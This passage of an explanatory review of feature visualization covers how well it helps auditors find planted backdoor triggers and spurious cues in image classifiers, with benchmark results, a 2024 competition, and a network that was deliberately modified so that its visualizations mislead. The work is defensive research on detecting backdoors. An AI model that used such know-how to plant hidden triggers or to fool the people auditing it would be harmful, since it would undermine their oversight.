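Some pictures were misleading. From the retrained generator's pictures, 96% of participants recognized the apple, but only 1% recognized the fork. Random guessing would have done much better, so the fork pictures must have looked more like one of the wrong options. An auditor with only these pictures might confidently investigate the wrong object.

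Every method failed on the style triggers. TABOR's average of 27% is above chance, but its pictures looked essentially like noise. Casper and colleagues suspect that the noise happened to resemble the correct option more than the others. Multiple choice can give this false impression of success because participants have to choose something. It also makes the task easier than an audit, where nobody provides a list containing the right answer.

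Casper and colleagues also tried replacing the participants with CLIP, a model that matches images with text and with other images. Its average confidence in the correct answer ranged from 6% to 21% depending on the method, and was lowest for the feature-level adversaries that helped people most. For the sandwich trigger, CLIP gave 95% confidence to the correct answer on adversarial patches, from which only 3% of people had recognized the trigger. But it also gave high confidence to "sandwich" on TABOR's noise, so it may simply have favoured that option.

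### Output units and inner neurons

With the CPPN parameterization, visualizing the output unit led to 37% correct answers, and visualizing the inner neurons led to 24%. The Fourier results do not help compare the two targets, because neither target did better than chance.

Casper and colleagues suggest that the trigger usually works through several neurons together, as in the earlier example of a tag spread over 100 units, and that many of the selected neurons show features unrelated to the trigger. If one of the ten pictures shows a fork and the other nine show insects and leaves, a participant has little reason to choose the fork. When the pictures are of the output unit instead, all ten are attempts to show what causes the abnormal output.

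The way they selected neurons may also have contributed. The output layer multiplies each neuron's activation h_j by a weight w_j and adds the results, so doubling the activation raises the logit by w_j h_j. In a made-up example, suppose one neuron responds to wing-like textures, with an average activation of 0.2 and a weight of 0.5. Doubling its activation adds 0.1 to the logit on average. Another neuron has an activation of 1 on images with forks and a weight of 5, but only one validation image in 1,000 contains a fork. Doubling its activation adds 0.005 on average, so it would rank far lower, even though it is the neuron the auditor needs. Ordinary images are therefore a poor guide to which neurons matter for a rare trigger.

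Part of the gap may be due to failed optimization runs, some of which returned plain grey pictures for inner neurons. A better optimizer might improve the inner neurons' score.

### Why the parameterization matters so much

The Fourier and CPPN searches maximized the same output in the same network, yet 10% of participants recognized the fork in the Fourier pictures and 83% recognized it in the CPPN pictures. The network had therefore learned something fork-like that the Fourier pictures did not show clearly. An engineer who saw only the Fourier pictures would have been wrong to conclude that nothing like a fork affected the output.

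This is probably because the parameterization acts as a prior. A Fourier search can represent any image, including many noisy ones that activate the unit strongly. A CPPN cannot easily represent fine noise, so its search has to raise the activation with larger shapes. This works well for triggers made of a few simple shapes, such as a smiley emoji or a green star. It works less well for textures, and none of the style triggers was recognizable in the CPPN pictures of the output unit.

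*Announcing the CNN Interpretability Competition*, which invited researchers to improve on these results, makes a similar point. It describes TABOR's prior as weak and the prior of feature-level adversaries as strong, and says strong priors should help because people can recognize all the triggers. The scores mostly fit this explanation. The Fourier searches and TABOR scored 12% to 18%, adversarial patches scored 30%, and the methods that use a generator or real photographs scored 39% to 47%.

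A strong prior helps when the trigger resembles what the prior favours. A generator trained on photographs can produce things like forks and sandwiches but not a hospital tag with the letters "MGH", so an auditor of the arthritis network could not expect the same success. The experiment also used only one software library, Lucent, for feature visualization, and other settings might have given better Fourier pictures.

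Keeping only the best runs could also hide triggers. For each method, Casper and colleagues generated 100 pictures and kept the ten with the best loss. In the earlier joint-and-tag example, pictures from searches that end at the damaged joint would fill all ten places, so none of the kept pictures would show the tag alone.

### Marking a trigger and ranking trigger images

Casper and colleagues also tested 16 attribution methods, under easier conditions. They pasted a patch trigger into 100 images and checked whether each method's map marked the patch's location. They scored each map by its pixel-by-pixel correlation with a mask that is 1 inside the patch and 0 elsewhere. As a baseline, they used an edge detector, which ignores the network.

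Only occlusion, which covers parts of the image in turn and measures how the output changes, consistently beat the edge detector in both networks tested. Five other methods, including the plain gradient, did modestly better than the edge detector on average. Occlusion may still fail on other faults, since it has known difficulties with very small features, very large features and combinations of features.

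In Denain and Steinhardt's test, attribution methods ranked trigger images above ordinary ones almost perfectly, but an attribution map only had to differ from normal networks' maps, not mark the trigger. Their result therefore need not contradict this one.

Suppose an image has 100 pixels and the trigger covers eight of them. A normal network's map highlights 20 pixels on the object, while the backdoored network's map highlights 20 different pixels, none of them on the trigger. The image gets a high anomaly score because the two maps are so different. But the correlation between the backdoored network's map and the trigger's location is about −0.15, so the method would pass a test based on the anomaly score and fail one based on locating the trigger.

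A low correlation also does not prove that a map is useless to a viewer. If a map highlighted two of the trigger's eight pixels and nothing else, its correlation would be only 0.48, but a person might still find the trigger at once.

### The 2024 competition

A competition at SaTML, a conference on secure and trustworthy machine learning, used the same benchmark. It ran from September 2023 to March 2024, and entrants had to beat the 49% that people had achieved with all nine methods together. Entrants submitted ten pictures or captions for each of the 12 triggers, and the organizers again asked 100 people to identify each trigger from eight options.

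MIT CSAIL's *Challenges and Prizes* ranks four successful entries. Yun and colleagues came first with a new record, followed by Moore and colleagues, Nicolson, and Tagade and Rumbelow. *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) describes how the entries worked.

The winning entry retrained an image generator to produce patches, as one of the original methods had done, but added a penalty for patches that resemble the target class. In the joint-and-tag example, where s is the joint damage and c the strength of the tag, this means maximizing

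max(s, 0.9c) − μs

where μ is the weight of the penalty. A damaged joint without a tag now scores 1 − μ, while a tag without damage scores 0.9. With any μ above 0.1, the search prefers the tag. Yun and colleagues also looked at which classes the backdoored network confused more than a normal one did, and used this to choose among the generated patches.

Moore and colleagues used a similar penalty. They then used CLIP to describe the resulting patch in words, and a diffusion model, another kind of image generator, to turn the patch and the description into a realistic picture. The descriptions, which Moore and Shriver published with their code, clearly identify the clownfish, green star, fork and donut. They describe the smiley emoji as a yellow object with a face, and the apple as a "blue and green object" in someone's hands.

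All four descriptions of style triggers were wrong. For the jaguar style, which makes the network predict a breed of dog, the description mentioned a dog standing in the grass. For elephant skin, which makes it predict "ice cream", the description mentioned a plate of food with a banana. In these two cases, the method seems to have recovered something like the target class despite the penalty. The final picture would still look realistic, which could give an auditor unjustified confidence in it.

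Nicolson's method, TextCAVs, produces words instead of pictures. It converts CLIP's representation of a word into a direction v in the audited network's activations and measures the class output's sensitivity to it, just as TCAV does with example images. It then ranks concepts by

S_suspect(v) − S_normal(v)

so a word like "fork" rises to the top if it affects "cicada" in the backdoored network but not in a normal one. A language model supplied the list of candidate words. This removes the need for someone to think of the cue, as long as the cue has a name and the list includes it.

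The entry by Tagade and Rumbelow is the closest to ordinary feature visualization. They optimized pixels directly, with weak priors, and rewarded differences between the generated images. They found that maximizing the logit tended to produce stronger features that the network had learned from ordinary images of the class, and these obscured the triggers. The joint-and-tag example predicts this problem, which here occurred in a trained network. They switched to an objective based on cosine similarity, which compares the direction of two lists of numbers and ignores their size, but ordinary features still obscured some of the triggers.

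### Four secret triggers

Casper and colleagues also planted four secret natural-object triggers, and competition entrants could use any method to find them. Each entrant had one guess per trigger and no list of options. The table shows the guesses, with each trigger's target class in brackets.

| Entry | Spoon (lawn mower) | Carrot (drum) | Chair (coho salmon) | Potted plant (punching bag) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
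| Yun and colleagues | Wooden spoon | Carrot | Chair | Flowerpot |
| Nicolson | Spoon | Carrot | Chair | Potted plant |
| Moore and colleagues | Spoon | Basket | Chair | Potted plant |
| Tagade and Rumbelow | Spoon | Carrot | Chair | Christmas tree |
| Nguyen (using SNAFUE) | Spoon | Barrel | White dog | Boxing gloves |

Fifteen of the 20 guesses were correct, and two entrants found all four triggers. These results are the best evidence so far that researchers can discover a trigger without seeing it first. Tagade and Rumbelow's three correct guesses are especially relevant because their method is a form of activation maximization.

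Nguyen's wrong guesses may be features that the network does associate with these classes, but not the ones that make it anomalous. Boxing gloves often appear with punching bags, and a barrel looks rather like a drum. Casper and colleagues had already listed this kind of error among the ways SNAFUE can fail. In another test, they added the four patch triggers to SNAFUE's collection of natural images, but it included the correct patch among its ten choices for only two of them.

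The entrants had several advantages over the arthritis engineer. They knew that the network had four more triggers, each a natural object, and they apparently knew the target classes. Both entrants who found all four triggers compared the backdoored network with a normal one. Normal ImageNet classifiers are freely available, unlike arthritis networks known to ignore the tag.

In their report on the competition, Casper and colleagues conclude that several methods can now help people find all the patch and natural-object triggers. Style triggers remain unsolved, possibly because current methods cannot display them or because people without special training cannot recognize a style even from a good picture.

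Other contests have asked for triggers without requiring that people recognize them. *The Trojan Detection Challenge* (2022) focused on backdoors designed to be hard to detect, and participants greatly improved on existing methods for detecting them and reconstructing their triggers. *Trojan horse hunt in deep forecasting models* (2026) describes a 2025 contest that asked entrants to identify triggers in models that forecast time series. Neither contest provides a new score on the ImageNet benchmark, where the 2024 record seems to be the latest published result.

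### How planted triggers differ from learned cues

Casper and colleagues warn that planting a trigger tends to create an especially strong association, so real faults may be much harder to find. The amount of altered data supports this. Each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes has about one in 1,000 of the images, so relabelling one image in 1,500 as a cicada meant that about 40% of the images labelled "cicada" showed forks instead. For a patch that works on any image, the share was about 25%. A hospital tag might be just as common among arthritis radiographs, but many learned cues will be rarer.

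Weaknesses in ordinary networks also seem less dependable than planted triggers. In a separate experiment, Casper and colleagues used SNAFUE to search for natural patches that make a ResNet-18 classify clothing as something related to traffic, such as a fire engine. Only one of 1,000 patches worked on at least half of the images, while the planted patches worked on more than 90%. Natural patches succeeded more often when the two classes were already similar.

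A planted trigger is also unrelated to its target class. The relabelled photographs show forks and no cicadas, so the network learns that a fork is enough. A cue that the network picks up by accident usually appears with the real object, and the network may need both. Such a cue may also look natural beside the object. Most people would be surprised to see a fork in a picture of a cicada, but they wouldn't be surprised to see tree bark.

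This difference matters for the penalty on resemblance to the target class, which the two highest-ranked entries used. The penalty works well for forks because ordinary cicada images contain none. Moore and colleagues implemented theirs with five typical images of the target class. If an engineer supplied five arthritis radiographs that all had the hospital tag, the penalty would steer the search away from the tag.

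An auditor also has to decide which output to investigate. Casper and colleagues always visualized the class that the trigger leads to, but someone auditing an ImageNet classifier would have to look at pictures for all 1,000 classes. The arthritis engineer has only five grades to check. The participants also never saw pictures from a network without a trigger, and every question had a real trigger among the options, so the experiment doesn't measure how often an auditor would see a trigger where there is none.

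## Whether visualizations predict responses to natural inputs

An auditor who sees a fork in a feature visualization of the "cicada" output still has to work out whether photographs of forks will activate that output. The theorems prove that this inference can fail, but people might get it right for most units of trained networks. Researchers have tested this by showing people what activates a unit and asking them to predict its response to new photographs.

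### Choosing the photograph that activates a unit

In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) ran this test on Inception-V1, with images optimized using Olah and colleagues' method. In the standard display, a participant saw nine images that activate a channel strongly, nine that activate it weakly, and two new photographs. One new photograph activated the channel very strongly and the other very weakly, and the participant had to pick the one that activated it strongly. The 18 reference images were either all optimized or all ImageNet photographs. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

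Experiment I had ten participants, all familiar with this type of network, and covered 45 channels. Experiment II had 23 participants, 13 of them laypeople, and covered 80 channels. It also varied how many reference images participants saw.

| Experiment | Reference images | Correct with optimized images | Correct with photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | 9 strong, 9 weak | 82% | 92% |
| II | 9 strong, 9 weak | 72% | 91% |
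| II | 1 strong | 64% | 73% |

Participants in Experiment I were close to chance without reference images, so the optimized images helped, but photographs helped more in every comparison. Those who saw photographs were also more confident, and they answered about 3.7 seconds faster on the questions they got right. Experts did no better than laypeople. Participants scored slightly higher on channels that looked especially easy to interpret than on randomly chosen ones, but the difference was not significant.

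The photographs may have had an advantage because participants also had to judge photographs. Borowski and colleagues reply that people mainly want to understand how units behave on natural inputs. An auditor usually wants this too.

A more serious limitation is that people judged photographs from the extremes of the activation range. The strongly activating photograph was among the 110, out of 50,000, that activated the channel most. Borowski and colleagues chose extremes deliberately to estimate the best performance people could reach, but this means people could score highly and still miss a cue completely.

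Suppose the arthritis network computes f₂ = max(s, 0.9c), where s is the joint damage and c is the strength of the tag. Suppose also that its optimized image shows a damaged joint without a tag. The engineer would always choose correctly between a badly damaged joint and a healthy, untagged one. She could only guess between two healthy joints, one with a tag and one without, although their activations are 0.9 and 0. If such pairs made up 1% of the test, she would score 99.5%.

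### Predicting what happens when part of a photograph disappears

Olah and colleagues argued that optimization can separate what activates a unit from what merely occurs alongside it. If so, people who have seen optimized images should be good at predicting which part of a photograph a unit responds to. *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues, 2021) tested this on 18 units of Inception-V1.

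Participants saw two copies of a photograph that strongly activated a unit, each with a square of 90 by 90 pixels covered in a uniform colour. The square's position minimised the unit's activation in one copy and maximised it in the other. Participants had to choose the copy that activated the unit more. Each of the five conditions had 50 crowdworkers. Four groups saw nine reference images and the fifth saw none.

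| Reference images | Correct |
|---|---|
| None | 60% |
| Optimized images | 67% |
| Photographs, a mixture of both, or photographs blurred outside one key region | 66–67% |

All the reference images helped, but the optimized ones had no significant advantage over the others. If participants knew some answers and guessed the rest, 60% correct means they knew 20% of the answers, and 67% means they knew 34%. The optimized images would then have given them the answer to about one question in seven. Simple rules that ignore the unit did nearly as well. Choosing the copy in which the main object was more visible gave 63%, as did choosing the copy whose square covered the more uniform area.

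Two of the researchers, who had designed the task, scored only 1 to 6 percentage points higher than the crowdworkers, so carelessness probably does not explain the crowdworkers' poor results. The squares may have contributed to the low scores, because a large square can cover several features at once. Scores tended to be higher when the two squares differed more in their effect on the activation.

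If people can't tell from an optimized image which region of a given photograph matters, they will probably find it even harder to guess which feature matters in photographs they have never seen.

### Larger networks and less extreme photographs

These results came from one fairly old network. In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) repeated the task of choosing between two photographs for 767 units from nine networks. The networks ranged from 6.8 million parameters (GoogLeNet, also called Inception-V1) to 89 million. Most were trained on about 1 million ImageNet images, but two were first trained on 400 million images from the web. The researchers collected more than 130,000 responses and kept the 76,000 that passed their quality checks.

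Participants scored about 80% for all the networks when the reference images were photographs. Optimized images were less helpful for every network tested with them. The researchers made none for the two vision transformers, a newer type of network, because they knew of no generally accepted method. Networks that classified images more accurately tended to have less helpful optimized images. Adversarial training made the optimized images for one design, ResNet-50, significantly more helpful, though still less so than photographs.

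For two of the networks, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel then kept the same reference images but took the photographs to be judged from a less extreme level, the 99th percentile of activations. A photograph at this level activates the unit more than 99% of other photographs do, but in a collection of 1 million, about 10,000 activate it more. Accuracy fell almost to chance with optimized reference images, and it also fell sharply with photographs as references. At the 95th and 85th percentiles, the researchers tested only photographs as references, and accuracy fell further.

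This matters for the arthritis engineer because f₂ can rank a tagged healthy joint below thousands of badly damaged ones. In the experiment, optimized images gave people almost no help at a comparable distance from the top of the ranking.

The researchers considered whether the harder test was unfair because a unit might respond to one feature at its highest activations and to another just below them, which would make the reference images irrelevant to the photographs. They found no separate peak of very high activations and concluded that all these photographs belong to the same range of behaviour. But two causes can still produce a smooth distribution. In f₂, damage and tags of varying strength could produce overlapping activations, and the photographs just below the extreme might contain the tag.

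### Whether the network processes visualizations like photographs

People's predictions depend on their perception as well as on the visualizations. Geirhos and colleagues instead compared how the network itself responds to visualizations and photographs. They first showed that the two responses can be unrelated by modifying Inception-V1 so that one of its units responds to feathers in photographs, while its optimized image shows something else, such as a donut.

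The modification uses a small classifier E, which outputs 1 for a photograph and 0 for an image from an optimization run. With D for the activation of a donut unit, F for that of a feather unit and k for a large constant, the new unit computes

A = ReLU(D − kE) + ReLU(F − k(1 − E))

For a photograph, E = 1, so the large k pushes the first term to zero and A = F. During optimization, E = 0, so A = D and the search produces a donut. Geirhos and colleagues modified every unit in the last layer this way, and the network's ImageNet accuracy fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

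Nobody had built such a switch into the original network, but visualizations and photographs could still take different paths through it. To test this, Geirhos and colleagues optimized an image for each class output, because everyone knows what these units should respond to. They then compared the activations each image caused in every earlier layer with those caused by photographs of the same class.

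Their measure is Spearman's rank correlation, which is high if the same units are strongly active for both inputs and the same units are weakly active. Even photographs of unrelated things cause somewhat similar activations, so they rescaled it:

similarity = (r_vis − r_diff) / (r_same − r_diff)

Here r_vis is the average correlation between the visualization and photographs of its class, and r_same and r_diff are the averages between two photographs of the same class and of different classes. With invented values of 0.32, 0.50 and 0.30, the similarity is (0.32 − 0.30)/(0.50 − 0.30) = 0.1, so the visualization is only slightly closer to photographs of its class than photographs of other classes are. A similarity of 1 means that the network treats the visualization like another photograph of the class.

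In about the first two thirds of the layers, the similarity was close to 0, meaning that the activations for a cat visualization resembled those for cat photographs about as little as the activations for pizza photographs did. The similarity rose in the last third. Two other correlation measures gave the same results.

Low similarity in the earliest layers is to be expected, since optimized images have unusual colours and textures. If photographs of the same class are hardly more alike in those layers than photographs of different classes, the score's denominator is also close to zero, which makes the score less stable. Geirhos and colleagues accept differences in low-level features but argue that a good visualization should match photographs in the middle layers, which are supposed to represent features such as parts of objects.

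### Whether different processing makes a picture misleading

Geirhos and colleagues conclude that feature visualizations do not explain how networks process natural images. They describe their check as necessary but not sufficient, so failing it is evidence against a method, but passing it does not guarantee that the method works.

A picture may be useful even if it fails the similarity check. A line drawing of a cat has no fur, lighting or background, so it would probably cause different activations from a photograph in many layers, but a person could still learn from it that a unit responds to cats. Optimized images for Inception-V1 also helped Borowski and colleagues' participants, although these images showed inner channels and the similarity check used class outputs. Failing the check therefore weakens the inference that the textures and parts in the picture drive the output on photographs,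 but the picture may still show the right object.

For a spurious cue, the check could even favour the wrong picture. If few arthritis radiographs are tagged, a picture of a damaged joint without a tag would cause much the same activations as most arthritis radiographs and score close to 1. A picture showing only the tag, which is the one the engineer needs, would score much lower.

### How the choice of dataset changes the examples

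Photographs helped people more than optimized images did, so an auditor might rely on photographs instead. However, they can show only what the collection contains. In the prediction experiments, both the reference photographs and the photographs people judged came from ImageNet, so people might not score as high on photographs from elsewhere.

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, found this problem in BERT, a language model. The sentences that activated a unit most could suggest one clear meaning in one dataset and a different meaning in another. Someone who looked at only one dataset would see a consistent pattern and have no reason to doubt it. Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the illusion partly to the geometry of BERT's internal representations and partly to the datasets, each of which covers only a narrow range of possible English sentences.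 They recommend using several datasets.

The same thing can happen with the arthritis network. In a collection of radiographs without tags, the images that activate f₂ most all show damaged joints. In a screening collection of healthy joints, half of them tagged, the top images all show tags, because a prominent tag gives 0.9 and an untagged healthy joint gives about 0. Each set correctly shows one trigger but omits the other. The engineer would learn more from the healthy joints, because that collection has no damaged joints to outrank the tagged images. She could choose such a collection without suspecting the tag, since she only needs images for which the output ought to be low. But the method fails if none of those images has a tag.

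Optimized images do not depend on a collection in this way, so they might help people more than photographs do when the new inputs come from a different source. The three prediction experiments do not test this, because they all use ImageNet. Someone who wants to deceive an auditor may be able to manipulate either kind of image. Geirhos and colleagues note that other researchers have shown that dataset examples can be manipulated.

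### Making visualizations more like natural images

Several methods try to combine the two approaches by optimizing images while pulling them towards natural ones. This might make visualizations better at predicting responses to photographs, but the methods' developers have mostly evaluated whether the pictures look natural and make sense to people.

In MACO, Fel and colleagues fix the strength r of each wave that makes up the picture at its average over ImageNet and search only for its position, or phase, φ:

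φ* = argmax of the average over τ of f(τ(F⁻¹(r·e^(iφ))))

F⁻¹ turns the waves into a picture, and τ is a random crop with added noise. Fel and colleagues chose this constraint because people recognize objects mainly from phase. They scored the pictures partly by their resemblance to real images of the class. A learned image generator would raise this score automatically, so they compared MACO only with methods that do not use one. Their scores apply only to class outputs.

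MACO's constraint would make stripes across the whole image harder to show than a small tag. Vertical stripes like those Adebayo and colleagues planted put nearly all their strength into a few waves. MACO holds these waves at their average strength, so it could not show such stripes at full contrast. A small tag spreads its strength over many waves, which the search could line up to form a tag in one place. This follows from the formula, but the scores do not test it.

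VITAL, the method of Görgün and colleagues, imposes a stronger constraint. For each channel, it sorts the activations for each real reference image from lowest to highest, then averages the sorted lists across images. It then searches for a picture whose sorted activations match these averages. This makes repeated patterns less likely, because they would produce too many high activations.

Suppose an early channel has four positions and responds only to tags. Its sorted activations are (0, 0, 0, 0) on an untagged radiograph and (0, 0, 0, 1) on a tagged one. If one reference in 20 has a tag, the search target is (0, 0, 0, 0.05), which does little to favour a clear tag. If every reference has one, the target is (0, 0, 0, 1) and the search adds a tag, even if the arthritis output doesn't depend on it. The amount of tag in the picture would therefore depend much more on how common tags are among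 the references than on how strongly the network relies on them.

Görgün and colleagues can reduce this problem by weighting each activation by its relevance to the target unit. They use this weighting mainly for inner neurons. In one of their examples, the images for a neuron that detects an ear also contain a background that is irrelevant to detecting it, and the weights help keep that background out of the visualization. But the weights come from an attribution method, and the watermark experiment showed that attribution maps can also highlight cues that a network ignores.

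The VITAL paper compared its method with MACO, ordinary Fourier optimization and an older method on five ImageNet classifiers, including two large vision transformers. The evaluation covered classification accuracy, similarity to real images and user studies of how understandable the pictures were. VITAL would probably also do well on Geirhos and colleagues' similarity check, because it directly optimizes for activations like those of real images. For the same reason, passing would be weaker evidence for VITAL than for a method that does not optimize for such activations.

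Zhou and colleagues derive their sampling method from a trade-off between activation and naturalness. Among all distributions q whose average activation reaches a chosen level, they look for the one closest to the distribution p of natural images. They measure closeness with the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is the average of log[q(x)/p(x)] over images drawn from q. The solution satisfies

log[q(x)/p(x)] = βf(x) + constant

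which is where the weights p(x)·exp(βf(x)) come from. A diffusion model supplies p and generates the pictures.

Zhou and colleagues tested the method on features that a second network had extracted from DINOv3, a vision model. They adjusted the competing methods to reach similar activations on 100 features, then compared the pictures using automatic measures of image quality. They also asked four people and two language models to rate from 1 to 4 how clearly each set of pictures showed a shared concept, without knowing which method had produced it. The average human rating was 2.92 for the method, compared with 1.92 for MACO and 1.95 for Pennisi and colleagues' method, which searches for a text prompt. Raters' descriptions of the method's pictures agreed slightly more with one another. The pictures were therefore easier to interpret, but the raters did not predict which photographs would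 activate a feature, so they could have agreed on a wrong or incomplete description.

### Whether a natural prior hides an unnatural cue

A stronger preference for natural images could remove the evidence that an auditor needs, if the network responds to something that rarely or never appears in natural images. With Zhou and colleagues' method, it is possible to calculate when this happens. Compare a picture of the object with a picture of the cue. If their activations are f_o and f_c and their probabilities as natural images are p_o and p_c, the method favours the cue only if

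β(f_c − f_o) > ln(p_o/p_c)

Suppose the object's activation is 10, the cue's is 15, and the picture of the cue is a million times less probable. The natural logarithm of a million is about 13.8, so β has to exceed 13.8/5, or about 2.8, to favour the cue. If the cue is rarer than the object and also activates the unit less, no positive β favours it. Samples of the cue might still appear, but increasing β would make them rarer.

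The risk is smaller if the prior comes from the network's own training data, which contains the spurious cue, and greater for an artificial trigger that someone planted in only a few images.

Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that a natural-image prior may miss "non-natural but model-relevant evidence", but their main experiments do not measure how often this happens. Realism scores cannot measure it, because a picture that leaves out an unnatural cue may score higher than one that includes it. A direct test would plant artificial cues, confirm that the network relies on them, and compare how often people find them in visualizations made with weak and strong priors.

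Casper and colleagues' trigger experiment comes closest to such a test. Their best method, which used an image generator, helped people much more than CPPN pictures of the output unit did when the triggers were natural objects, but somewhat less when they were pasted patches. This would be expected if a prior for natural images helps people identify natural triggers and hinders them with artificial ones. However, the generator method searched for a small patch to insert into photographs, while the CPPN method optimized a whole image, so the difference may not come from the prior.

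## Spurious cues found in ordinarily trained networks

Feature visualization has also exposed cues that nobody planted. These cases are the strongest evidence in its favour, because the networks are ordinary and the people viewing the images often had no particular cue in mind. But the true cues aren't known in advance, so someone has to add or remove a suspected cue to test whether the network uses it.

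### Dumbbells, sharks and woks

In *Inceptionism*, an early example from Google, Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka (2015) optimized images for several classes of an image classifier, starting from noise and requiring neighbouring pixels to be correlated. The images for "dumbbell" showed dumbbells with muscular arms attached. The researchers had proposed visualization as a general check on what a network has learned, and they mention no earlier suspicion about arms. They guessed that the network had never seen a dumbbell without an arm holding it. They do not report removing the arm from a photograph, or showing the network an arm alone, to see how the output changed.

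The pictures are still fairly good evidence that arms matter. A constraint on neighbouring pixels favours smooth images, not arms, so the arms probably came from the network. Suppose again that s is the strength of the object and c the strength of the cue. If the output were simply s, the gradient would never push the search towards an arm. It would if the network computed something like

f₃(s, c) = s + 0.5c

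which has its only maximum at (1, 1), where both the object and the cue are present. In f₂ = max(s, 0.9c), by contrast, the hospital tag could stay out of the picture because it was an alternative to the joint damage. Visualizing a class output should therefore work better for cues that add to the evidence for the object than for cues that can replace it.

The picture does not show what effect the cue has by itself. With f₃, an arm without a dumbbell gives 0.5, a third of the maximum, which might or might not be enough for the network to predict "dumbbell".

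In 2019, researchers at Google and OpenAI introduced activation atlases, which apply feature visualization to a whole collection of images. The researchers run the images through a network, place similar activations near each other on a map, average the activations in each cell of the map, and optimize a picture for each average. *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* uses one million randomly chosen ImageNet training images.

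Carter (2019) describes an activation atlas for the class "great white shark" that showed water and triangular fins, as expected, but also something that looked like a baseball. Carter took this to suggest that the network confuses the red stitching on a baseball with a shark's open mouth. *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* supports this idea with a test in which adding a baseball to an image could change the network's classification from grey whale to great white shark.

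The network seems to have learned a pattern that baseballs and sharks share. Baseballs presumably do not appear alongside sharks in the training photographs, so the baseball is not quite a spurious cue. OpenAI's *Introducing activation atlases* gives a clearer example from an atlas that compares woks with frying pans. The atlas suggested that the network uses noodles as evidence for a wok, and adding noodles to the corner of an image made the network misclassify it.

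In both atlas examples, a picture suggested the cue and an experiment confirmed it. The image collection had to contain something that activates the network in the same way as baseballs or noodles, but nobody had to pick out images of them beforehand. *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* warns that an atlas shows only activations that occur in the sampled data. An atlas made from untagged radiographs would probably have no cell for the hospital tag.

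### Searching every class in ImageNet

These examples came from looking at a few classes. Singla and Feizi searched more systematically in *Salient ImageNet* (2021). They used a ResNet-50 with adversarial training, and measured how much each neuron in its second-to-last layer contributes to a class:

ψ_j(x) = w_j φ_j(x)

Here φ_j(x) is the activation of neuron j on image x, and w_j is the weight that connects this neuron to the class output. The logit is the sum of these contributions and a constant. Singla and Feizi averaged each neuron's contribution over the training images that the network assigned to the class, and examined the five neurons with the highest averages.

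Crowdworkers on Amazon Mechanical Turk judged whether each neuron responded to a core attribute, which belongs to the object, or to a spurious one. For each neuron, they saw the images that activated it most, maps of where it was active, and "feature attacks", which alter an image to maximize the neuron's activation.

Researchers tested the importance of these attributes by adding noise to the core or spurious regions of images. *Spurious Features Everywhere*, by Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues, reports that this made no significant difference to classification performance. The crowdworkers' labels therefore show which attributes people consider irrelevant to the object, but not whether those attributes are enough to produce the prediction.

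Neuhaus and colleagues set a stricter standard. They call a spurious feature harmful if it can make the network predict the class when the object is absent. For example, a bird feeder is harmful if the network predicts "hummingbird" for an image of a feeder without a bird.

They also used a different method to choose what to visualize. A bird feeder is visible in 15% of the training images of hummingbirds, and part of one is visible in another 15%. Averaging each neuron's contribution over the images can hide such a cue. Suppose one neuron responds to the cue and contributes 4 to the logit on 15% of the images and nothing on the rest, while another contributes 1 on every image. Their averages are 0.6 and 1, so the neuron that responds to the cue ranks lower. But it ranks higher by variance, because its contribution has a variance of 0.15 × 0.85 × 4² = 2.04 and the other neuron's has a variance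 of 0.

Neuhaus and colleagues therefore used principal component analysis, which finds the combinations of neurons whose contributions vary most across the images of a class. Each combination is a vector v_l of length 1, and its contribution to the logit is

α_l(x) = ⟨1, v_l⟩ ⟨ψ(x) − ψ̄, v_l⟩

where ψ(x) lists all the neurons' contributions, ψ̄ is the class average, and 1 is a vector of ones. Suppose there are two neurons, and an image's contributions exceed the average by (3, 1). With v₁ = (0.8, 0.6) and v₂ = (−0.6, 0.8), the two combinations contribute 1.4 × 3 = 4.2 and 0.2 × (−1) = −0.2. The total is 4, the same as 3 + 1, so the method divides the logit into new parts without changing it.

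This choice could miss a cue that appears in every image of a class. If every arthritis radiograph had an equally prominent tag, the tag's contribution would not vary within the class, and no component would represent it. Ranking by averages would work better in that case.

The network has 2,048 neurons in this layer, so each class has 2,048 components. For each of the 128 components with the greatest variance, Neuhaus and colleagues made a synthetic picture by starting from a uniform grey image and maximizing α_l for 200 steps, staying within a fixed distance of the grey image. They kept the ten components whose pictures the network most confidently assigned to the class.

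A machine learning researcher then looked at these ten components for each class. For each component, the display included the synthetic picture, the five training images with the largest α_l, and heatmaps of the regions responsible. The researcher marked a component as spurious if it met three conditions:

- The synthetic picture mainly showed something that does not belong to the class.
- The five training images consistently showed the same thing.
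- The heatmaps did not mainly highlight the class object.

Each class took about 45 seconds, and all 1,000 took about 13 hours. The researcher marked 337 components. A second person checked them and removed 15, leaving 322 from 233 classes.

To confirm these cues, Neuhaus and colleagues collected photographs from the web that showed a cue without the object. Four ImageNet classifiers assigned their examples to the class associated with the cue. The classifiers labelled bees on a bird feeder "hummingbird", although ImageNet has a class for bees.

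This evidence is much stronger than the evidence from the dumbbell pictures, because the errors occur on real photographs and in several networks. But Neuhaus and colleagues used the components to find the photographs, which favours images that trigger the error. The examples therefore show that a feeder can be enough to cause the error, but not how often it is. A photograph of a feeder may also contain leaves and flowers that suggest a hummingbird. Removing only the feeder from such photographs would test its effect more precisely.

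### What synthetic pictures add to real images

Neuhaus and colleagues say that the components and their most activating training images are in principle enough to identify a spurious feature. But those images all come from the hummingbird class, so they usually show the feeder and the bird together. The synthetic picture shows the feeder without the bird, which helps a person judge whether the feeder alone could produce the prediction.

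Earlier, the network's confidence in the synthetic pictures had also determined which ten components the researcher saw. The synthetic pictures therefore narrowed the search and indicated harm, while the real images made it possible to name the cue. Another group could label the same components without seeing the synthetic pictures, to measure their contribution separately.

To use this method, the arthritis engineer would need the training radiographs, including some with the tag. She would also have to adversarially train a second network on them, because Neuhaus and colleagues expected an ordinary one to produce meaningless noise. She would then have to hope that the second network learned the same cue as the one she is auditing. On ImageNet, most of the cues found in the adversarially trained network also affected a wide range of other classifiers, probably because the cues come from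 the shared training data.

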